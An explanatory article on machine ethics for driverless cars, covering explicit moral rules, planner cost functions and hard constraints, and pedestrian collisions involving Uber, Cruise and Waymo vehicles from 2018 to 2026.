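# Explicit Moral Rules for Autonomous Vehicles and the Pedestrian Collisions Behind Them

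## What is machine ethics, and how does a driverless car choose what to do?

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines whose behaviour takes moral considerations into account. It took shape in the mid-2000s among philosophers and computer scientists. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) described it as the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, and distinguished it from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers. One of their examples was an out-of-control driverless train with five workers on one track and a child on the other. Driverless trains were already running in Paris and Copenhagen, but their software could not represent such a choice.

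A driverless car far more often faces more ordinary choices, such as how closely to pass a cyclist or whether to brake for something its software cannot identify. Allen and colleagues thought it was not enough to rely on the engineers' good sense, because hundreds of people contribute to a complex machine, different teams build its parts, and often nobody can predict what the whole will do in a new situation. They concluded that the machine itself must be able to assess whether its options are morally acceptable.

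### Implicit and explicit ethics

In 2006, the philosopher James Moor drew an influential distinction between machines that are implicit ethical agents and machines that are explicit ones. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its mechanism by its designers, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns of the ground. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information and applies general principles to the case at hand. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 restatement for general readers, places both in the middle of a scale. Below them are machines that merely have ethical effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Above them are full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will, with adult humans as the standard example.

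A car can have systems of both kinds. An emergency brake that activates whenever radar detects an obstacle closer than a set distance is implicitly ethical. It protects pedestrians, but its code doesn't represent pedestrians or any duty towards them. Software that stores the rule "reject any path with more than a 1 per cent chance of striking a person" and checks each path against it has an explicit moral rule, meaning a moral requirement that the software itself represents and applies.

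A car with a single stored limit falls well short of an explicit agent in Moor's sense, which handles a variety of situations and works out reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. In 2009 Moor still called a sophisticated explicit agent futuristic. Moor also argued that, because people disagree about ethics, the most credible test of a machine's competence is whether it can justify its decisions. The car can at least begin to do this with a log showing that the software rejected a path for exceeding a stated limit, while the emergency brake can supply only a distance.

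### Top-down and bottom-up design

A second distinction is where a machine's good behaviour comes from. *Artificial morality* (2005), by the same three authors as *Why Machine Ethics?*, sorted strategies for producing it into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down designer starts from a stated principle, such as a limit on the risk a car may pose to pedestrians, and works out what the machine must do to satisfy it. A bottom-up designer gives the machine examples or feedback and lets it learn. For example, a neural network trained on many hours of careful human driving learns to slow the car near crossings because the people in the recordings did.

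Both approaches have weaknesses. Allen and colleagues noted that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that some cannot be computed because an action's consequences have no natural end. They argued that training may be an unreliable way to produce moral machines, since childhood is an unreliable way to produce moral adults. Learned behaviour is also hard to inspect. An engineer can read a limit of 1 per cent in the code, but has to infer from tests what a network has learned about crossings.

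Top-down design does not always produce explicit ethics. An engineer may reason carefully from a principle about human life but put only a braking distance in the software. Hybrid designs are also possible. A natural one for cars uses a learned component to estimate the probability that a person is ahead and a written rule to determine how the car responds. How well this works depends on the information the rule receives.

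### From a dark shape to the brakes

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of such systems in the EU, divides the task into steering, speed control, detecting and classifying objects, preparing and executing a response, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It separates operational functions, which take milliseconds, from tactical ones such as choosing a lane, which take seconds. The task does not include choosing the destination.

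A car is travelling at 50 km/h on an unlit road, with a dark shape in its lane 60 metres ahead. At that speed, 13.9 metres per second, it will reach the shape in 4.3 seconds. The figures in this example are invented, and real systems differ in how they divide the work.

A driverless car first uses its sensors to detect what is on the road. A camera records an object as a patch of pixels slightly darker than the road. A lidar, which measures distance by laser, returns a dozen points from the object's upper surface, and radar returns a faint echo. The car's software receives only these measurements, without any detail that fell between the laser beams or was too dark for the camera.

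Detection software groups the dozen points into a candidate object, draws a box round it and attaches a score, say 0.55, for how likely it is that something is really there. The software keeps the candidate if the cut-off is 0.5, but with a cut-off of 0.6 it would drop the candidate, and the later stages would plan as if the road were empty. When the software keeps a candidate, it passes on the box and its score, usually without the raw points.

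Classification assigns the box a type. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 75 per cent to debris, 20 per cent to "unknown" and 5 per cent to a person. It can pass on all three probabilities or only the most likely label. If it passes on only the label, a later rule about people can't take the 5 per cent probability into account.

Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into one object with a position and a speed, and discards boxes that appear only once. It works best when the object's label stays the same. In the fatal collision at Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the label kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026).

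Prediction then estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds. Debris will stay where it is, but a person might stand up or walk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) represents each road user's future as a bell curve, an average path with a spread around it, so anything about the future that does not fit a bell curve is lost. Its plotted examples cover two seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, so a planner with that horizon would not yet take into account the shape at 60 metres.

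The planner is the part of the system that compares possible paths and chooses one, along with a speed. The controller turns that choice into a steering angle and brake pressure. The brakes receive only a number, such as a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, without the uncertainty or the reason behind it.

Some newer cars replace most of this chain with a single learned network that turns camera images into steering commands, which leaves fewer places to add a written rule.

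### Cost functions and hard constraints

Most of the moral content of a conventional system is in the planner. The planner usually scores each possible path with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for risk, delay, discomfort and rule-breaking. It then chooses the path with the lowest total. Risk here means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.

In the planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues built, the risk part of the score has this form:

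risk cost = (w ÷ N) × the sum, over every road user and every future moment, of γ × R

R is the expected severity of a collision with that road user at that moment. The discount γ lets the designer make later moments count for less than earlier ones, N is the number of road users, and w weights risk against other goals such as making progress. These settings have moral consequences, even though none of them looks like a moral principle. For instance, dividing by N means the same danger to one person adds a tenth as much to the score when there are ten road users in the scene as when there is one.

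On the dark road, suppose the planner has three candidate paths for the next five seconds. Path A keeps the car's current speed and lane. Path B brakes gently and stops about 12 metres short of the shape. Path C keeps the current speed and steers round the shape, crossing the centre line. Striking a person carries a penalty of 100 points, so a 5 per cent chance of doing so carries a penalty of 5.

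| Path | Chance of striking a person | Risk | Delay | Discomfort | Rule-breaking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hold speed and lane | 5% | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| B: brake and stop short | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6.1 |
| C: steer round | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6.5 |

The car chooses path A and drives on at 50 km/h towards something that has a one in twenty chance of being a person, because the total penalty for stopping is slightly higher than the penalty for that risk.

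A hard constraint is a condition that a path must meet to be considered, however well it scores otherwise. If the constraint is that no path may carry more than a 1 per cent chance of striking a person, the planner rejects A before comparing totals and chooses B, which has a total of 6.1.

The engineer could have reached B without a constraint by giving risk more weight. Multiplying the risk column by 1.3 gives totals of 6.5 for A, about 6.1 for B and about 6.7 for C. But if the delay penalty for B rises from 4 to 8, perhaps because there is traffic behind, A has the lowest total again. The constraint rules out A however large the delay penalty is. Allen and colleagues matched hard constraints to absolute duties in moral philosophy, and soft constraints, which the machine may stretch in pursuit of other goals, to prima facie duties, which weightier duties can override.

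A constraint can fail because it relies on an estimate. If the classifier had output only "debris", the car would have estimated a zero chance of striking a person and allowed path A. A constraint can also rule out every path. If the car had first detected the shape at 12 metres, it would have needed nearly 14 metres to stop, even braking hard at 7 metres per second squared. With a lorry in the other lane, there might have been no permitted path left. The designer therefore has to specify what the car does when every path is ruled out.

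### False alarms, misses and the minimal risk condition

Two kinds of error can occur throughout the chain. The car can raise a false alarm, responding to a hazard that is not there, as when it brakes hard for a shadow, or it can miss a real hazard and fail to respond. The European Commission lists false and missed detection among the hazards that arise without any system fault, so a car can run over a person even when every component works as designed.

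Moving a cut-off trades missed people against false alarms. Imagine 1,000 faint night-time candidates, of which 10 are people. A strict cut-off keeps 100 candidates, including 7 of the people, which means 93 false alarms and 3 misses. A looser one keeps 400, including 9 of the people. It finds 2 more people but adds 298 false alarms, each of which may startle a passenger or cause a rear-end collision. Better sensors and classifiers can reduce the number of false alarms for a given number of misses, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

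Detecting an object too late can do as much damage as missing it. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical car approaching a crossing at night, where poor light and a partly hidden object keep the classifier's confidence low. The software classifies the object too late, and the car nearly hits it. They recommend braking by default when confidence is low, which means accepting more false alarms.

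When a car cannot or should not continue its trip, its designers intend it to reach a minimal risk condition, which EU law defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Where it should stop is less settled. According to BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, a car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed UN guidance that also allows for stopping in lane, leaving the motorway or finding a parking space. The proposal says the requirements do not fix the end state.

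The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objected to that looseness. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stopped state a system can manage, any system that can stop achieves it, and the standard requires nothing more. The Center proposed separating the condition a system can attain from the one it is expected to attain. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys key sensors, so the car cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best the system can attain, but it still counts as a failure. The system is expected to reach the shoulder because the road and the rest of the vehicle would have allowed it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane satisfies both conditions.

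The distinction is useful because an instruction like "stop safely" leaves out so much. A car has to keep moving to reach the shoulder, and that can cause harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian beneath it while pulling over after a collision.

### Driverless cars and driver assistance

All this matters most when nobody in the car is expected to catch the error. Many cars on sale can steer and keep their distance, but their systems count as driver assistance. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, states that such systems help with the driving but don't take it over, and that the driver remains responsible throughout. It classes them as level 2 on the scale published by the engineering association SAE. Only an automated driving system, at levels 3 to 5, may allow the driver to disengage, and at level 3 a human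 must still be ready to take over. UNECE also acknowledges a risk with driver assistance, because drivers tend to supervise it less closely as it improves.

When software can't identify a shape on the road, it can leave the judgement to a human driver if one is in charge, but a driverless car has to decide for itself. Regulators have begun to set a standard for those decisions. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. One of the resulting texts, a draft UN regulation on approving such vehicles, is in a six-month objection period that began on 30 July, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of the participating countries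 object.

The requirement to perform as well as a competent driver concerns results, so a manufacturer might meet it with implicit ethics alone, through good sensors and well-chosen weights. The case for explicit rules must therefore rest on how a car handles something like the dark shape. That depends on what the car notices, how much risk it accepts before it slows down, and whether anyone can state a moral limit precisely enough for software to apply.

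## What happened when automated cars hit pedestrians?

Four collisions in the United States between 2018 and 2026 show the effects of such choices on real roads. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. A Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her. A Waymo robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In Dallas, an SUV threw a man against another Waymo, and he died. The public record gives at least a rough timeline for each collision, enough to separate what the car failed to perceive from what its designers had decided it should do.

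### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a wide, streetlit road. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US. The agency had the car's logs to work from.

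The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The logs show no sensor fault, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
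| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the car's way |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the car had already detected it) and from a typical goal for objects of that type. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the woman as a new object. A single position reveals no movement, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software gave her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle, which was to continue along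 the lane. She was walking steadily across the road, and a few successive positions would have shown this regardless of the label.

Labelling the woman correctly might not have prevented the crash either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although it could predict their path from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalkers, using motorised dummies as pedestrians. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Where she crossed, a decorative brick path on the central reservation looked like a footpath, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

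### Action suppression

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software still had a plan to steer round the woman. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk, which passengers feel as a jolt, is the rate at which deceleration builds up.

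In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression." The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and to look for another path. It also gave the operator time to take over, though the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms.

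After the one-second pause, the software checked whether braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact and the alarm sounded. The operator began to steer with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Most of the drop from 45 mph came from the car slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

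The logged speeds allow a rough calculation of how these rules affected the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, but the jerk limit prevented the car from braking that hard immediately. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach maximum deceleration, which is longer than the car had, and it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. A setting that looks like a matter of passenger comfort therefore changed the impact speed by roughly 10 mph.

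Slowing down also gives a pedestrian time to get clear. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system on. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to pass the crossing point before it arrived, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal. A rule that permits hard braking only when the car can prevent the collision is therefore risky, because the software may be wrong about which collisions it can prevent.

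Action suppression was a moral judgement as well as an engineering one, because Uber accepted a one-second delay in every real emergency in exchange for fewer violent stops in false ones. Its worry about false alarms was reasonable, given the risk of rear-end collisions. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in 18 months, although the NTSB did not link those crashes to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a short pause can make sense in a system under development, but it objected to Uber combining the pause with a decision not to brake for collisions that the car could no longer prevent. The decision not to brake is much harder to defend than the pause, because by then the software had had a full second to rule out a false alarm, and braking would almost certainly have helped the woman.

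The failure to recognise a person pushing a bicycle was purely technical. So was the loss of her tracking history, which had no benefit that could have justified the risk. The lack of any provision for jaywalkers is harder to classify. It was a gap in the prediction software, but it also meant that the car protected people less if they broke the rules for crossing.

### The operator and Uber's safety culture

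Uber relied on the operator to make up for these weaknesses. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency and had to judge whether a collision was imminent or the software had made a mistake. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down for about a third of the drive. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

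The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed the operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB also cited the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

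The software's one-second pause is easier to justify if an alert person is ready to take over, but Uber had evidence that its operators were not always alert.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. The software now kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for the possibility that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also went back to two people per car. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the simulated car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the collision.

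Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result doesn't rule out more false alarms at 45 mph, where a car has to react to things much further away. Still, the changes were easy to specify because action suppression was a written rule with a number in it, which investigators could find and describe exactly, and Uber could delete.

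### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran robotaxis with no human operator on board. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Parts of Exponent's report are redacted, and Koopman advised readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. This makes the details that are unfavourable to Cruise more credible.

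The light turned green and both cars moved off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal, and walked across the Cruise car's lane. In the 2.6 seconds she was in that lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph. Its software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman still thought the car had potentially broken California law, which requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as needed to keep the person safe.

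Oncoming traffic blocked the woman's way, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. By then the Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could end in a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. One of the Cruise car's cameras recorded the impact. About a second later, the software stopped tracking her, apart from a few intermittent detections, and the car began to speed up gently again.

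The impact with the Nissan sent her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car and 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking at that moment, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Instead, its speed rose slightly. The software sent a braking command a quarter of a second before impact, but the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her at 18.6 mph. Its front left wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

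The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Its collision detection had classified the crash as a side impact, partly because the woman was so close that the car's own bodywork hid much of her from the lidar. According to Cruise's statement on the two reports, this classification led the car to pull over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. The car moved off and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her body's resistance to the car's movement made a wheel slip, and the car stopped when the software detected this. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

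The moral judgement in the first part of the crash was the decision to let the car accelerate towards a person based on a prediction. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left the car less time to react if anything unexpected happened. Holding the car at 5 mph until she was out of the junction would have delayed it by a second or two.

The decision to let the car move after a collision without human approval was also a moral judgement, because it put the convenience of traffic ahead of the safety of someone who may be under the car. Clearing the road is a reasonable aim, and Koopman suspected that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars had made the company keen on it. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If it had waited for them, they could have instructed it to stay where it was. The Stanford Center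 for Internet and Society had warned that a minimal risk condition could mean little more than a car that has stopped. The San Francisco car had stopped, but it did further harm because it then moved again to pull over.

The misclassified impact, the blocked lidar, the lost track and the map error were technical failures, but a different rule could still have kept the car still. A rule against moving when the software detects a person close to the car would have allowed the pullover, because the software did not register that the woman was there. Koopman proposed that the car should not move until it has established the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath. Under that rule, the woman's disappearance from the tracking a few seconds earlier would have been a reason to stay still. The car could have followed the rule with its existing sensors if it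 had kept a record of the people it had recently detected.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but nobody pointed it out at those meetings. Cruise tried to play a full video, but in three of the meetings connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and its chief executive left.

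### Santa Monica, January 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, also runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, one of them had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica and turned left into 24th Street, where parents' cars were stopped in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old ran out from between two of those cars, and the Waymo hit her.

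Official descriptions differ slightly. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its inquiry, it wrote that the child had run from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video from the school and the car, describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. She had come from its left and was almost past it when its front right corner struck her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb.

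Waymo's blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the difference matters a great deal, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

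The model appears to be Waymo's NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Fortune (2023) described it as a stand-in for the best possible human driver, one who never gets tired or distracted. Waymo had used it before, including after one of its cars killed a small dog in San Francisco. It is a demanding standard for reaction time, but Waymo has not released video of the Santa Monica crash, which The Robot Report noted makes the 14 mph figure difficult to verify.

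Even if the figure is accurate, it may measure the wrong thing. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objected that a model of this kind begins when the child comes into view. It compares how fast two drivers react from the same speed, but leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going that fast. Children often appear from between stopped cars at school drop-off, so a competent driver slows down before seeing one.

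The Waymo would probably have stopped before it reached the girl if it had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would, over the same distance, stop a car going up to about 16 mph, the square root of 17² − 6². This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that the girl would have run out the same distance ahead of the car and uses Waymo's published speeds, which are approximate. But it suggests that the caution Koopman had in mind would not have required the car to crawl past the school.

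Waymo's argument also has some merit, because the car was already traveling 8 mph below the limit. But it had just turned a corner, and the public record doesn't show whether it was going slowly out of caution about the school or because it was still accelerating.

### What counts as unavoidable?

Koopman was responding to more than one company. Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, had hit the door of a parked car as the car's driver opened it. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman asked whether a careful driver who had, for example, seen someone park on a busy shopping street would have expected the door to open and slowed down or moved over. Cruise had similarly written that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman in San Francisco.

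That description of the San Francisco crash is hard to reconcile with Exponent's finding that prompt braking would have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent defended the car by arguing that a human driver could not have reacted that quickly. Koopman pointed out that Exponent kept changing its standard of comparison, using the software's superior predictions to justify accelerating towards a pedestrian and then human reaction times to excuse the late braking. Exponent also conceded that at least some human drivers would have braked or taken evasive action in such a situation.

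Whether a crash was avoidable depends on how long before impact one starts measuring. In Tempe, Uber's car could not have braked in time to avoid the woman with 1.2 seconds left, but could easily have done so with 4 seconds left. In San Francisco, the last chance to avoid contact came with about 0.78 seconds left, and a driver worried about a woman stranded in traffic would have started slowing down 4 seconds earlier. A company that measures from the moment its software recognised the danger will find many more crashes unavoidable than one that measures from the moment the danger became foreseeable. Recognising the danger late can even help the company's case, because it leaves the car less time to act.

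No technical failure has come to light in the Santa Monica collision. As far as anyone outside Waymo can tell, the car detected the child promptly and braked hard. That leaves the moral judgement of how fast to drive past gaps that may hide a child, when slowing down delays passengers and other traffic. A rule about people the car has detected can't cover this, because the car can't detect a hidden child until it is nearly too late. The rule would have to refer to the place, the time of day and the gaps hidden from the sensors.

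NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 January 2026 into whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo was already under scrutiny because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The NTSB is investigating separately. In September 2026 it still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and had not announced a probable cause.

### Dallas, August 2026

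On the night of 7 August 2026, a man left a shop on Maple Avenue in Dallas and stepped into the road away from any crosswalk. An SUV hit him from behind and threw him about 30 feet into the opposite lane, where he struck the left rear side of an empty Waymo. He died in hospital. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the police have said nobody was at fault, although the SUV was doing about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

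According to Waymo, its car was travelling at 24 mph when it detected the man stepping into the far side of the road, about 150 feet (46 metres) away. Waymo said the car began to slow in case he continued into its lane, and was moving at 5 mph when he hit it. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, which relied on the Dallas police, also reported that the car had slowed, and added that the man hit its left rear.

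In both this crash and the one in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and sent them into the path of an empty robotaxi in the next or opposite lane.

| | San Francisco, 2023 | Dallas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi's response to the pedestrian before the first impact | Sped up while she crossed its lane | Slowed down when he stepped into the road |
| Robotaxi's speed at contact | 18.6 mph | About 5 mph |
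| Where it made contact | Front, then a wheel ran over her | Left rear side |
| What it did next | Stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet | Stopped and stayed |

In *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault*, the commentator Brad Templeton (2026) argued that contact with the Waymo was unlikely to have caused the fatal injuries, because it was moving slowly and the SUV had been going fast. Templeton also thought the Cruise car could have been more cautious in San Francisco. It was empty, had nobody behind it at the light, and did not need to pull away quickly towards a pedestrian who was behaving erratically. The Nissan would still have hit her, but the Cruise car could have stopped before reaching her.

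The Dallas case doesn't show that Waymo's software would have handled the San Francisco crash well. The man in Dallas was heading towards the Waymo's lane, and slowing down for someone who may be about to cross in front of the car is ordinary defensive driving. The woman in San Francisco had already left the Cruise car's lane, so to slow down for her, the software would have needed to treat her as a continuing risk because of what another driver might do.

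The moral judgement in Dallas was the decision to slow down without stopping. Templeton calculated that the Waymo could have stopped in 28 feet under full braking, and it had 150 feet available. But there were vehicles behind and beside it, and people often step into the far side of a road without crossing further. If a car stopped for every one of them, it would cause frequent disruption and some rear-end collisions. There was no obvious technical failure. Software that predicted the SUV's collision with the man might have stopped the Waymo earlier, but Templeton thought this would be very difficult to do reliably, particularly at night.

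Templeton also considered whether the car should have sped up. The man hit it near the back, so if it had kept going at 24 mph it might already have passed him. Templeton didn't recommend this, because the car could not have predicted where he would land and braking is safer in nearly every case. Braking when the outcome is uncertain can therefore be the right rule even if it leads to a worse result in a particular case.

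Another suggestion was that robotaxis could drive more cautiously when they are empty or when nobody is behind them, since hard braking then puts fewer people at risk. All three robotaxis in these crashes were empty. Templeton saw a legal obstacle to such rules. If a car drives more carefully when empty, then after a crash with a passenger on board, the company will have to explain why it did not use the more careful setting. A court will consider only the cases where the company's choice of when to be more careful turned out to be wrong. Templeton thought this could lead developers to avoid making such distinctions at all.

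## Why is a person lying in the road hard for a car to recognise?

Pedestrians hit by cars are usually on their feet, often crossing the road, but occasionally they are already on the ground. They may have fallen because of illness or drink, been knocked down by another vehicle, or lain down to harm themselves. Someone lying down usually can't get out of the way, and gives a car's sensors much less to detect than someone standing.

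### How often it happens

Japan has unusually detailed figures because its national accident database has recorded since 2012 which pedestrians were lying on the road just before a vehicle hit them. *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road* (Koh, Hitosugi and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 2,452 cases from 2012 to 2018, about one a day nationwide. Of these people, 797 died within 24 hours, 784 needed at least 30 days of treatment, and 871 had milder injuries. They made up 7.8 per cent of all pedestrian deaths in the database but only 0.4 per cent of non-fatal casualties. About a third of them died, compared with 2.6 per cent of all pedestrian casualties.

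Such a database omits drivers who notice someone on the road and stop, so it can't show how often cars encounter people lying down. More than 80 per cent of the recorded collisions happened at night. Most were in rural areas and within 1 km of the victim's home, and the vehicle was usually going straight ahead.

Koh and colleagues then compared the people who died with those who survived, using a statistical model to separate the effects of different factors. The odds of death, meaning deaths divided by survivals, were about twice as high at night as by day. Compared with the slowest collisions, they were about 3 times as high at 20–30 km/h, 8 times as high at 30–40 km/h and 17 times as high at 40–50 km/h. The exact multiples should be treated with some caution, because the model also adjusted for which part of the body had the worst injury, which may itself depend on speed. Still, the odds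 rose steeply with speed, contrary to the common assumption that being run over is equally dangerous at any speed. A car that recognises the person too late to stop can therefore still reduce the danger considerably by braking. Over the last 10 metres, braking at 7 metres per second squared slows a car from 50 km/h to about 26 km/h.

Most drivers will never experience a kind of collision that happens once a day in a country of over 120 million people, but a large fleet of driverless cars might. In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) define an edge case as a new or rare situation that still needs specific attention from designers. They judge rarity by whether a full-scale fleet would meet the situation often enough for it to be a problem.

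### Few images to learn from

A camera-based detector learns what people look like from labelled images, and in most driving datasets nearly everyone is standing or walking. Images of people lying in the road are difficult to collect because somebody has to lie there while a car drives towards them.

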